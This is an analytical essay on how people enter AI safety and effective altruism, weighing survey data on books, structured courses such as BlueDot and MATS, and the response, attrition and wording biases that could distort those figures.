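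Six books matter most here. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that people might be unable to control a machine far more intelligent than they are. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* (2015) introduces effective altruism, focusing mainly on choosing charities and careers. The physicist Max Tegmark describes possible futures with advanced AI in *Life 3.0* (2017). In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord ranks AI as the largest threat to humanity's survival. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

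### Books in the EA Survey

In 2018, the survey question about how people first heard of effective altruism had one option for books, articles and blog posts, and a separate option for *Doing Good Better*. Moss separated books from articles in 2019 and dropped the option for *Doing Good Better*. The organisers merged books and articles again in 2020 and have kept them merged.

| EA Survey | Book | Article or blog post | Combined |
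|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6% | 4.5% | about 11% |
| 2020 | – | – | 9% |
| 2022 | – | – | 13.1% |
| 2024 | – | – | 12.7% |

The combined figure for books, articles and blogs in the last column rose from 9% to 13.1% after 2020. That increase is too large to be just chance, but it doesn't show that books became more common. If books had stayed at 5% while articles and blogs together grew from 4% to 8%, the combined figure would have risen by about as much. Books were the most common of the three in 2022, but that could be true whether or not their share had grown.

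In 2024, 220 people who had ticked the combined box gave more detail: 111 specified a book, 65 an article and 24 a blog. If they were typical of those who ticked it, books made up a little over half of the 12.7%, or roughly 6% to 7% of everyone who answered. That may be slightly too high, because in 2019 people who had chosen a book were more likely to give details than people who had chosen an article. Either way, the share is close to the 6% of 2019.

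Newcomers also did not rely on books more than earlier arrivals had. The combined category accounted for about 9% of the newest cohort in 2024, less than its share of the whole sample.

### Which books people named

Books by Peter Singer and MacAskill were the most common answers. Of the 139 people who gave details about a book in 2019, half mentioned Singer and 35% mentioned *Doing Good Better*. In 2024, 33 of the 111 named *Doing Good Better*, 23 named Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, 10 named his *The Most Good You Can Do*, and another 10 mentioned a book by him without giving the title. HPMOR came next with five, so at most five people named *Superintelligence*, *The Precipice* or any other single book about AI.

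Some of the people counted under "book" had come through Yudkowsky's own novel, HPMOR, which weakens the claim that books replaced his writing. The list undercounts people who came through the novel, because others mentioned it after ticking LessWrong. In 2024, Yudkowsky came third among all the writers whose books, articles and blog posts people named, with 3.7%, far behind Singer (34.7%) and MacAskill (18.9%). Neither Bostrom nor Ord made the top five.

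The book figures leave out some people whom a book reached indirectly. MacAskill went on Sam Harris's and Joe Rogan's podcasts to promote *Doing Good Better*. Of the 115 people who gave details in 2019 about the podcast that had introduced them to effective altruism, 63% (about 72) mentioned MacAskill. Adding them to the 139 who gave details about a book would increase that group by about half. But people who heard him interviewed may never have read the book, and it wasn't about AI.

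Books mattered more as a later influence. In 2024, 36% of highly engaged respondents said a book had been important for getting them involved, compared with 18% of less engaged respondents. Slightly more of the highly engaged, 40.5%, said the same of effective altruism groups. Moss has pointed out that people credited groups more often than books, even though many more had read a book about effective altruism than had attended a local group.

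### Where people first heard about AI safety

These figures are about effective altruism. Only a survey that asked about AI safety itself could show how often a book was someone's first contact with it.

In 2022, Esben Kran and a colleague surveyed people already engaged with AI safety. They expected about 100 responses, according to *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety*, the announcement of the survey's first version. They shared it on the EA Forum, in a Facebook group on AI safety and elsewhere. Among other things, they planned to compare people's first exposure and initial impressions with the arguments they now found convincing. That could have shown whether a book had only introduced people to the subject or had also persuaded them.

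LessWrong readers complained almost immediately that some compulsory questions were ambiguous, and one closed the form rather than give answers that were probably wrong. The question about how much people had read was also flawed, because it counted a forum post the same as a book. Someone who had read all of the Sequences would have scored several hundred, compared with one for someone who had read only *Superintelligence*. Kran replaced this question with a list of learning tasks people might have completed.

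For the revised version, *Seeking survey responses* invited a different population: people from the effective altruism and rationality communities, whether or not they were involved in AI safety. On the form, Apart Research, Kran's AI safety organisation, warned that some questions were "designed to be inherently ambiguous" and promised to publish the results on LessWrong and the EA Forum.

Apart Research doesn't seem to have published the results. The closest thing to a result is a comment under *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a review of several other surveys. The commenter offered to privately share an anonymised survey of 70 people about arguments for AI risk, summarised as "what converted you". This was probably the same survey, though the commenter didn't give its title. If so, it fell short of the 100 responses Kran had hoped for. In a sample that size,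 a book that had introduced a tenth of respondents would have been named by only seven people.

The same discussion includes slight evidence that books and essays weren't the only ways in. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field, surveyed people interested in AI safety. Based on when the responses arrived, one of its organisers estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. This estimate is about how people found the survey, not how they found AI safety. Still, a survey offering only "book" or "essay" as an answer could have missed many people.

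### Who credited *Superintelligence*?

One writer with a background in data science asked members of an AI safety course's Slack workspace what had convinced those who already worked in machine learning. Three such people answered. They had first heard about AI safety from sources including 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but all three said *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them.

A fourth person then commented that they had answered the same message without mentioning *Superintelligence*, although they had read it and thought well of it. The writer explained that this person wasn't one of the three because they had become interested in AI safety before taking up machine learning. So three out of three people credited the book, or three out of four if the fourth person is included. Neither figure is strong evidence about the profession, especially as everyone the writer asked had already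 joined a course on AI safety.

Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 AI researchers outside the safety community, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Some of the others may have known *Superintelligence* without knowing that term, but the result doesn't suggest that books had made the field familiar to most researchers.

A larger survey, in June and July 2022, gives a better idea of how many people had read the book. The host of AXRP, a podcast about alignment research, asked people to rate 24 resources from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful), and 99 people gave usable ratings. They rated only resources they had spent more than half an hour on. *Superintelligence* scored 2.6 on average. Its ratings added up to 166, so about 64 people, or nearly two-thirds, must have rated it. Only the 80,000 Hours podcast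 had a higher total, at 167.

Respondents paid to do technical alignment research also rated *Superintelligence* highly. Its total in this group was the third highest, behind conversations with researchers and talks by them. But in 2022 it wasn't among the five resources they were most likely to recommend to newcomers. The only book in that five was *The Alignment Problem*, Brian Christian's 2020 account of the field.

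The Sequences weren't on the list, so these ratings can't show whether *Superintelligence* had more readers than the Sequences. Respondents also didn't have to say whether they had read the book before or after becoming interested in AI safety. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, which did ask about influence, Bostrom's and Ord's writing each came well behind Yudkowsky's.

### Free copies

The effective altruist charity 80,000 Hours spent $1.04 million in 2022, about 40% of its marketing budget, on free books for people who signed up to its newsletter. At one point, according to the charity, subscribers could choose from its own career guide, *The Precipice*, *Doing Good Better* and *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's book about the long-term future. The charity sometimes stopped the offer because demand was so high.

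A question about first contact would probably miss these books' influence, even if they persuaded thousands of people to work on AI. To get a free copy, a reader first had to find 80,000 Hours, which is a separate answer option in the EA Survey. Someone who ordered *The Precipice* also received emailed updates from 80,000 Hours on research and on opportunities to work on existential risk. If that person later joined an AI safety organisation, it would be hard to separate the effect of the book from that of the emails.

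The organisers of two smaller giveaways followed up with their readers. In one, Effective Altruism New Zealand sent out 1,244 copies of *Doing Good Better* and emailed recipients a survey three months later. The survey had 298 responses by the end of 2019. About half of the respondents had finished the book, and 29% of those who answered a question about careers said it had made them reconsider theirs. That is about 66 people, or 5% of the copies sent, assuming nobody who ignored the survey had reconsidered. The organisers didn't report how many people changed jobs or whether any went into AI safety.

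The other giveaway was on TikTok, where a series of videos led 359 people to order *Doing Good Better*. Of the 58 who answered a follow-up survey, 35 had read at least some of the book and four reported getting more involved in effective altruism. The organiser didn't think the book had made a large difference to any of their lives. One recipient later joined an introductory course on effective altruism but had applied two months before ordering the book.

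Both giveaways used a general book about doing good, so they can't show what effect a free copy of *Superintelligence* or *The Precipice* would have. The only evidence on that comes from individual stories, such as Hobbhahn's and Wu's.

### The 2025 book

Even if *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recruited thousands of people, that would not clearly show that books had replaced the essays, because much of the argument is the same. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in Asterisk, traces roughly the first two-thirds of the book to ideas that had circulated on mailing lists, in white papers and on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, mostly between 2005 and 2008. The book is, however, far easier to finish than the Sequences. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares describes it as concise, about 60,000 words long and meant for a broad audience.

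Someone who enters AI safety through this book in 2026 might never have read an essay from the Sequences, but they would still have read Yudkowsky and much of the same case for worrying about AI. Their survey answers would be evidence that books are displacing the essays, and also that Yudkowsky is still influential. A reader who came through *The Precipice* would be a clearer example of a book taking the essays' place.

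There are no figures yet on how many people the new book has brought into the field. It came out in September 2025, too late for the 2024 EA Survey. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with its authors had received millions of views. MIRI also said it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. The early signs it listed were about awareness among the public and conversations with policymakers, the book's two main audiences.

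The most detailed data on an audience come from a public talk Soares gave about the book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the talk. They were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies could proceed largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

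The talk therefore changed some minds, at least briefly, though attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. It can't have introduced many of them to the topic, since only one of the 89 had heard nothing about it before and 73 had already heard at least a moderate amount. Only four were undergraduates, and 13 were retired. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether people had read the book or were considering a career in AI safety.

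## Did structured courses become the main way in?

Structured courses have probably become a normal step into AI safety, but they don't seem to be where most people first hear of it. The largest provider, BlueDot Impact, had trained more than 10,000 people by 2026. The best follow-up data come from its 2022 course, where about five in six of the participants who later worked in the field already worked in it or hoped to when they applied.

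### How a course works

BlueDot grew out of AGI Safety Fundamentals, and most of its courses still follow the same pattern. Applicants describe their background and plans, and the organisers put those they accept into groups of four to six people with similar knowledge of machine learning and AI safety.

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* describes the 2022 version of the course. It begins with an optional introduction to machine learning. Then, each week for seven weeks, participants spend about two hours on core readings and an exercise and discuss them with a facilitator for an hour and a half. The first half covers the reasons to worry about advanced AI, and the second covers proposed technical solutions. Participants then have four weeks for a project of their own, such as training a small neural network, reviewing the literature on a question or looking for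 odd behaviour in a language model.

The organisers meant the course for people who had already come across the subject. They said people usually did so through *Superintelligence* and other books, effective altruism, LessWrong, friends, blogs and Rob Miles's videos, and they thought the course was needed because there was no easy way to get from there to current research. They advertised the summer 2021 course on AI safety mailing lists and to effective altruism groups, where most readers would have known about the topic.

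They also sent every applicant that summer a free book on AI safety. Someone who took the course could truthfully have said in a later survey that they had read one of the main books, even if they received it after applying.

### From ten people to ten thousand

The course began with a conversation in November 2020 between Ngo and Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group. At the time, Cambridge's only regular AI safety activity was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post. Keen newcomers often lacked the background to follow the discussion and didn't come back. Ngo drew up a reading list, and ten leaders of local AI safety groups tried it in early 2021, partly so they could teach it themselves.

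That summer, Erwan expected about 50 applications for the first large course and received about 260. Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were looking for things to do online.

| Course or year | People |
|---|---|
| January to March 2021 (trial) | 10 |
| Summer 2021 | 168 |
| 2022 | 342 offered places on the alignment course; 400 participants according to BlueDot |
| 2023 | 900 |
| 2024 | 3,500 |
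| By 2026 | more than 10,000 in total |

The 400 for 2022 and the figures from 2023 onwards come from BlueDot Impact's *About us*, which doesn't specify whether 900 and 3,500 are yearly numbers or running totals. Running totals seem more likely. If the numbers are yearly, BlueDot had trained 4,800 people by the end of 2024. But it was still giving its total as over 5,000 when it had raised $35 million, which was probably after it raised $25 million in 2025. That would leave very few people for 2025, the year it began running courses every month. Either way, around half of BlueDot's participants have taken part since it gave the total of over 5,000.

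The totals also include people who took courses in biosecurity, so not all of the 10,000 were studying AI. BlueDot plans to train 100,000 people in AI safety over four and a half years, according to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, an appeal for funding for a different training programme.

University groups taught the same material to people who don't appear in these totals. The Cambridge organisers offered their guides and resources to any local group that wanted to run its own version. In 2023 MATS was directing more of its advertising at AI safety student groups because they had grown recently. There is no series of figures for these groups comparable to BlueDot's, which is a serious gap because university groups scored far higher than the online course in Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey.

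### What participants already knew and wanted

AI Safety Support also asked people what would help them in its early 2021 survey, when the course was still a trial. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were especially keen on reading lists, overviews and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. The respondents had become interested in AI safety without the course, but one of the survey's organisers later recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of them had asked for help without knowing it already existed.

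The same analysis covers 61 AGI Safety Fundamentals participants who described their next steps. Most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship, and many planned to read more or to start or finish a degree. Only two said they would seek funding. The published results don't include how the participants first heard of AI safety or what they had read before the course.

The summer 2021 participants gave a better idea of their starting point. On average, the 83 who filled in a feedback form put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. They gave both figures at the end, so the first depends on memory, but the average respondent seems to have thought such a career more likely than not before the course began. Of the respondents, 49% reported no change in their concern about the danger, 42% had become more concerned and 5% less concerned.

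Most of the readings were new to them, though, with an average novelty rating of 6.9 out of 10. The typical respondent had apparently arrived with a strong interest in AI safety but had read little of the research. One had been considering a career in the field on and off for five years, and another had been meaning to read some of the texts for several years. There were exceptions, including someone who would probably not have taken AI safety seriously without the course.

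*2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024) reports a much larger follow-up. The organisers looked up the 342 people they had offered places in 2022, using LinkedIn, personal websites and a survey of former participants. They compared what these people were doing in 2024 with what they had written on their application forms.

| Situation when they applied | Working on AI safety in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Already working on it | 18 |
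| Hoping to work on it | 85 |
| No stated interest in such a career | 20 |
| **Total** | **123** |

The table is based on the same assumption as the organisers' calculations, that the 18 people already in the field stayed in it. The total is 36% of the 342, although the published figure is 37%.

Anyone who already hoped to work on AI safety must have heard of it before the course, so the course was the first contact for at most 20 of the 123, or 16%. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 20 just hadn't made any career plans, and all of them had been interested enough to apply for a course on AI alignment.

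The organisers believe that most of the 20 would not be working on AI safety without the course, and that it helped the other 85 find suitable roles sooner. They may be right, but they had no comparison group. The field was growing, and some of the 85 would surely have found jobs anyway. The 100 or so applicants who didn't get a place could have served as a rough comparison, though they were presumably weaker candidates.

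Later results are harder to interpret. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, an advertisement for a talk, reports that around 1,000 of the more than 5,000 people BlueDot had trained were in "high-impact jobs". That is about a fifth, but it covers all of BlueDot's subjects, and there is no figure for how many had such jobs before taking a course.

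Even if courses introduce few people to AI safety, a large share of newcomers may take one. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) puts the number of technical AI safety researchers at about 500. If all 123 people from the 2022 course were technical researchers, they would have made up about a quarter of that total. Some probably worked in policy or operations, which would lower the share, but counting people from other years' courses and from student groups would raise it. It is quite possible that most people who entered the field after 2021 had taken a course, but none of these surveys covered a broad enough group to confirm it.

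### The essays inside the syllabus

A course could replace the essays or assign them to more people. AGI Safety Fundamentals mostly left out Yudkowsky's writing. Neither the early 2022 syllabus, in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, nor the revised one from later that year has a core reading by him.

The revised syllabus has 35 core readings in its seven main weeks, if a choice of one post out of three counts as a single reading. By Ngo's estimates they take about 11 hours in total. The optional list has more than 70 entries, and four of the works on it are wholly or partly Yudkowsky's:

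- *The power of intelligence*, an essay from 2007, when Yudkowsky was writing the Sequences
- *General intelligence*, from 2017
- a 2018 podcast conversation with Sam Harris
- *AGI ruin*, a pessimistic list of reasons to expect catastrophe, from 2022

Ngo described the conversation with Harris as probably the best standalone introduction to the risk, but left it optional. A participant could do all the required reading without encountering anything by Yudkowsky.

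They would still have read a good deal by people close to Yudkowsky. Both syllabuses assign *Four background claims* by Soares of MIRI and part of a paper on the "intelligence explosion" by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then Yudkowsky's colleagues at the institute. Both also assign a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so everyone who did the core readings had read part of that book.

At least five of the core works on Ngo's list appeared on LessWrong or its companion site for technical research, the Alignment Forum, including Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and Ngo's own *AGI safety from first principles*. A full count isn't possible from the list alone because it doesn't name websites. The course therefore exposed people to the forum's writing, even though it skipped the forum's founding essays.

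Ngo's course also depended on existing writing. In a comment on the early syllabus, someone who had worked on RAISE, an earlier and unsuccessful attempt to build an AI safety course, concluded that Ngo's was doing better because it used existing materials, while RAISE had tried to create its own. Ngo agreed that this was part of the explanation and added that there hadn't been time to write much new material.

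The course covers only some of the topics in the Sequences. Its readings deal with machine intelligence, the goals an AI might acquire and methods for controlling it, but don't include the essays on probability or self-deception. Someone who took the course instead of reading the Sequences would have learned more about current AI research and very little about how Yudkowsky thought people should reason.

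Some people read the essays, or popular versions of them, before taking a course. One participant in the 2021 trial had assumed that any superintelligent machine would pursue goals on a grand scale, an assumption they associated with introductions by Yudkowsky and the blog Wait But Why. One of the course readings persuaded them that this wasn't logically necessary.

MIRI's place in the syllabus shrank within a year. In the early version, MIRI's kind of research shared a week with interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Soares's account of the institute's mathematical approach was a core reading. By late 2022, interpretability had its own week, MIRI's kind of research shared the final week with AI governance and career advice, and Soares's piece was optional.

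The course seems to have moved further in this direction since. *Technical AI Safety*, one participant's summary of BlueDot's six-week course in 2025, covers filtering training data, ways of training models to behave well, tests for dangerous abilities, and deception by AI models. The work it mentions includes Anthropic's research on sabotaged training data and the testing organisation METR's approach to evaluation. The summary lists topics instead of readings, so there is no 2025 count to compare with the 2022 counts.

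### Courses on the way to MATS

MATS comes at a later stage than an introductory course, and its records show how easily having taken a course can be confused with having entered the field through one. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, according to Rocket and colleagues, MATS told possible applicants that its ideal candidate would know as much about AI safety as someone who had completed the Fundamentals alignment course. People could reach that standard by taking the course or by reading on their own for a few years.

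Several earlier MATS cohorts took a more advanced course, Alignment 201, after they had been accepted. MATS replaced it with discussions of AI safety strategy that winter, because time was short and participants' feedback had favoured a change. Suppose 50 people got into MATS after years of reading LessWrong and then took Alignment 201 as preparation. A survey would correctly show that all 50 had taken a structured course, even though none of them had come into the field through one.

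The 2026 MATS application form could have provided the best data so far on how many people take courses. MATS asked roughly 2,200 applicants whether they had been involved with AI safety courses, research programmes or organisations. A fault in the form swapped two of the follow-up questions, so people who ticked "research program" were asked for details of courses and vice versa. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the main tick boxes still worked. MATS could therefore calculate what share of applicants had taken a structured course, but it published only an analysis of how many boxes people ticked.

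The number of boxes applicants ticked hardly predicted whether a mentor would rank them as possible participants. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one would have ticked more boxes only slightly more often than chance (a score of 0.525, where 0.5 is a coin toss). The length of time applicants had been involved in AI safety was a slightly better predictor, with a score of 0.597 among the 1,235 who gave a usable answer. The boxes recorded only broad kinds of involvement, and someone who had taken five courses could tick the same box as someone who had taken one, so these results don't show that courses are useless preparation.

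MATS has room for few of BlueDot's graduates. Completed applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth MATS cohort to 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Only about 120 people, or roughly one in eighteen, received offers that summer. About a quarter of the applicants (569) had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so the rise in applications overstates the number of new people. In its advice to applicants, MATS suggests other research programmes such as SPAR and technical boot camps such as ARENA and ML4Good. Many people now enter the field through a series of programmes, with an introductory course near the beginning.

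Surveys of former MATS participants cover what they did afterwards in more detail than how they arrived. MATS ran one in 2024, which 72 people from the first four cohorts answered, 46% of the total. About 78% were working on AI alignment, for an organisation or independently. LessWrong posts were the most common kind of publication, at 45%, so people were still using the forum after joining the field, however they had first found the field.

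One of the 72 mentioned Yudkowsky's essays without being asked about them: "Besides reading the sequences, MATS was the most significant event of my life." This is only one person, but the essays and a structured programme clearly both mattered to them, and they ranked the essays higher.

A further survey by MATS in 2025 had 123 respondents. The most common answers about how the programme had helped were research or technical skills (32), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). These all help people get a job in AI safety, and people would normally need to know about the field before wanting that help. Neither survey's published results include a question about how respondents first came across the field.

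### The researchers of 2024

AE Studio's 2024 survey reached about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30, ranging from newcomers to people who led organisations. Berg reports that only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, so the other 60% must have arrived after about spring 2022, when AGI Safety Fundamentals was already well established. This makes the survey well timed for comparing courses with essays.

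AE Studio's survey was mainly about personality, moral values and views on research. The published write-up has no results on how people entered the field, what they had read or whether they had taken a course. The survey also can't be used to estimate how many newcomers read LessWrong, because AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting there and on the EA Forum.

Researchers' choices of where to donate their survey reward offer a small clue. AE Studio donated $40 for each eligible respondent, who could pick the recipient. The amounts reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) correspond to 93 choices, of which 37 went to AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects in teams, and 26 to MATS. About two-thirds of the donations therefore went to programmes that train new researchers. Some of these respondents may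 have been former participants who wanted to give something back, while others may just have thought the programmes needed the money.

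## How much of the pattern could come from who answers and how they are asked?

Differences in who answered the surveys probably exaggerated LessWrong's early importance to effective altruism, but they can't easily explain the later decline. They could explain all of the apparent rise in how much of the Sequences LessWrong readers have read, because that would require less uneven response rates. Simple arithmetic gives an estimate of how uneven the rates would have to be in each case.

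### Where organisers advertise

Suppose that a share p of effective altruists first heard of the movement on LessWrong, and that these people are r times as likely as everyone else to answer a survey. They will then make up pr / (pr + 1 − p) of the respondents. For example, if 125 of 1,000 effective altruists came through LessWrong, and 60% of them answer but only 20% of the other 875 do, then r = 3 and 75 of the 250 respondents will have come through LessWrong. The survey will show a share of 30%, when the true share is 12.5%.

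If 12.5% of a community came from LessWrong, the odds would be one person from LessWrong for every seven from elsewhere. If people from LessWrong were three times as likely to respond, the survey would show three for every seven. A bias that stays the same from year to year makes every year's share wrong, but it doesn't change the ratio between one year's odds and another's. Response bias could create a false decline only if it shrank over time.

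Critics of the first EA Survey, in 2014, thought it might have oversampled LessWrong readers. The organisers had shared the survey on LessWrong, but it didn't appear on the websites of Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, GiveWell or Singer's charity The Life You Can Save. Of the respondents whose route Hurford and colleagues could track, about half had followed the LessWrong link. Gregory Lewis, who had given feedback on the analysis, compared this to surveying Oxford's Christians by asking priests to spread the word. If the Catholic priest is keen and the evangelical pastor declines, Oxford's Christians will look overwhelmingly Catholic. Lewis wouldn't have been surprised if the survey had oversampled LessWrong readers by 5% to 10%, and he wouldn't have been very surprised if it had done so by a factor of three. A larger sample wouldn't have reduced this kind of error.

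Hurford and colleagues tried to address these worries in a long appendix. They found that people who reached the survey through LessWrong, Facebook and personal invitations gave similar amounts to charity and mostly supported similar causes, so it might not matter much which group was overrepresented. (Their table and text are inconsistent on whether the groups differed on existential risk.) But similar donations don't show that the groups had similar first contact, and people who followed a LessWrong link surely differed from the rest in that respect.

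The team also messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the EA Facebook group and offered them a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the group's volunteers, but the sample was so small that even a gap of 35% to 53% in the share of students wasn't significant. The test compared Facebook users only with other Facebook users, so it couldn't show whether the survey had too many LessWrong readers. The organisers' best evidence on that question was that LessWrong came second in 80,000 Hours' survey of its own members, a sample with different biases.

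Lewis accepted that the raw counts were still useful as minimums, and those counts also limit how large the bias could have been. Todd estimated that there were at most 2,000 effective altruists, so the 255 respondents from LessWrong were at least 13% of the total. On that estimate, LessWrong's recruits were at most about 3.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else, and the ratio could be that high only if all of them answered.

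The bias would have to be about 7.5 times as large in 2014 as in 2024 to explain the whole decline, and six times as large in 2014 as in 2020, although posts on LessWrong invited readers to take part in both 2014 and 2020. In a more realistic worst case, LessWrong's true share started at about 13%, rather than 34%, and fell to between 6% and 7%. This depends on Todd's estimate, but even if there were 4,000 effective altruists in 2014, there would be no decline only if nearly all of LessWrong's recruits had answered.

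Slate Star Codex helped to distribute the 2017 survey, and Mulcahy and colleagues warned that they might have oversampled its readers. They also warned that different groups had promoted the survey to different degrees. A commenter from 80,000 Hours said it had mentioned the survey only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. The commenter thought that if 80,000 Hours had promoted the survey more, it could have more than doubled the number of responses and tilted them towards people it had introduced to the movement. Slate Star Codex ranked just above 80,000 Hours that year, so another newsletter mention might have reversed their order.

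Oversampling Slate Star Codex readers probably inflated LessWrong's share too, since so many people read both. So it is unlikely to explain why LessWrong dropped out of the top five sources among people who joined in 2016.

Screwtape tested how advertising affected the number of responses to the 2023 LessWrong census. During December, Screwtape asked people with a following in the community to share the census, spaced out the requests and watched for jumps in responses. Two podcasts, The Mindkiller and The Bayesian Conspiracy, announced it around 11 December, and LessWrong put a banner on its front page around 28 December. The podcasts produced a higher peak and the banner a longer increase, but both brought in a similar total number of responses. None of the other announcements had a visible effect.

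The banner may have done less well because it came later, when podcast listeners who also visited the site had already answered. But respondents' accounts don't match the graph. Only 16 people said they had found the census through The Bayesian Conspiracy, while 413 said LessWrong. Perhaps many listeners heard about it on the podcast, went to the site to find it and ticked "LessWrong".

Casual readers seem to make up a smaller share of respondents when fewer people hear about the census. In the four censuses from 2016 onwards with reading figures, the share who had read at least half of the Sequences rose as the number of respondents fell, from 51% in the largest sample to 69% in the smallest. Screwtape also guessed that the jump in reading between 2016 and 2022 came from a smaller and keener group of respondents. For that to explain the whole rise in the share who had read nearly everything,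 those readers' response rate relative to everyone else's would have to be about 2.2 times as high in 2022 as in 2016.

### People who left

A cohort's figures also depend on who has stayed. If LessWrong brought in 30 of 100 joiners, and 60% of those 30 but only 30% of the other 70 are still around to answer a survey, LessWrong's apparent share rises from 30% to 46%.

The calculation is the same as for advertising, with r = 2, and the two biases multiply. If LessWrong's recruits were twice as likely to stay and three times as likely to answer the survey, their apparent share would be 72%.

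This problem affected the EA Survey's figures on engagement. In 2020, people who had joined earlier reported being more involved in the movement than recent recruits did. Rethink Priorities suggested that people might become more involved over time, that less involved people might drop out, or that recent recruits might be less inclined to get involved. One of its analyses covered only the 807 people who had joined between 2017 and 2019, because fewer of them would have had time to leave. Limiting the figures on first contact to recent recruits would reduce the bias from people leaving, but it would also leave out the years when LessWrong mattered most.

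Dropouts alone are unlikely to explain why LessWrong declines both between survey years and between cohorts within one survey. The decline between years would look too large if LessWrong's recruits left faster than other people, while the decline between cohorts would look too large if they left more slowly. They can't have done both over the same period.

People put off by a source are even harder to count. If two essays each recruit 40 readers, they get equal credit in a survey of people in the field, even if one also convinced 60 other readers that the whole subject is ridiculous.

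The EA Survey has asked about bad experiences, but only of people who still answer it. In 2020, 13.2% said personal contacts had had a negative influence on their involvement, and 9.6% said the same of 80,000 Hours. These two sources drew the most complaints, though Rethink Priorities thought this was probably because so many people had encountered them. The 13.2% wouldn't include anyone who had left for good because of an unpleasant local group.

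### Who runs the survey

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users which effective altruism resource had influenced their careers most. 61% named 80,000 Hours, and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. The following year, only 20% of Open Philanthropy's respondents put 80,000 Hours among their four most important influences.

The way 80,000 Hours found its respondents explains much of the difference. It advertised the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast, and on its website, social media and the EA Forum. It also emailed everyone it had advised and people who had reported that it helped them get a particular job. Team leaders sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. This is a sensible way to find out how the charity helps its users, but the 61% doesn't measure how much it matters to people in AI safety generally. Someone who entered the field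 after reading the Sequences and never visited 80,000 Hours' website had little chance of seeing the survey.

Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey wasn't anonymous, so people had a reason to be generous to the funder and its projects. Open Philanthropy ran it to improve its decisions about grants, and leaders of several organisations on its list, including 80,000 Hours, CEA and MIRI, advised on the design. Staff also read each person's answers and extracted their career plans for the advisers who set the weights.

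The lack of anonymity probably didn't create the strong result for Yudkowsky's writing, because people had less reason to exaggerate what they owed to a set of old blog posts. The advisers' weights also mattered less than one might fear, since the main results hardly changed when Open Philanthropy left out the roughly 30% of respondents with the lowest weights.

Non-response wasn't a serious problem either. Even if all 25 people who didn't answer had shared an influence, its share would have risen by only about ten percentage points. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. One guideline was that an adviser should be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to stop an invitee being barred from the field, and advisers can only make that judgement about people they have heard of.

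### Memory and wording

People answering first-contact questions may have to recall something that happened more than five years ago. Mulcahy and colleagues pointed out that people may also have heard about effective altruism from several sources within a short time and not know which came first. Including an answer such as "I don't remember" removes some guesses, but not the errors of people who are confident and wrong. The influence question is less prone to these errors because people can tick several answers and don't have to put them in order.

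The 2014 survey shows that people can misreport even the very recent past. Hurford and colleagues asked respondents how they had found the survey and compared the answers with the links they had clicked. Only 45% of those who used the LessWrong link named LessWrong, and only 22% of those who used the Facebook group's link named the group. Some hadn't given a usable answer, and others may have got the link from a friend. Still, if someone can click on a LessWrong link and then credit a friend, people probably blur "LessWrong" and "personal contact" just as much when they describe how they found a whole movement.

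It isn't clear which way these errors push the trend. Someone who joined in 2010 might have forgotten a conversation with a friend but remember LessWrong because they went on to read it for years, which would make LessWrong look more important in the early cohorts. But they might equally remember the friend and forget the link the friend sent.

Changes to the list of answers can create trends by themselves. The 2011 LessWrong census had no option for people whose highest qualification was from high school, so many of them ticked "none". When Alexander added the option in 2012, the share answering "none" dropped sharply. In the 2024 EA Survey, "the online EA community" declined as an influence, probably because the organisers had added the EA Forum as a separate answer. The merged category for books and articles also hides changes.

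How written answers are coded can also affect the results. In 2024, the EA Survey's organisers moved 64 of the 170 "other" answers about first contact into existing categories. When comparing LessWrong censuses, Screwtape counted answers such as "don't remember, probably SSC" as Slate Star Codex, and was suspicious of how much this raised the blog's share.

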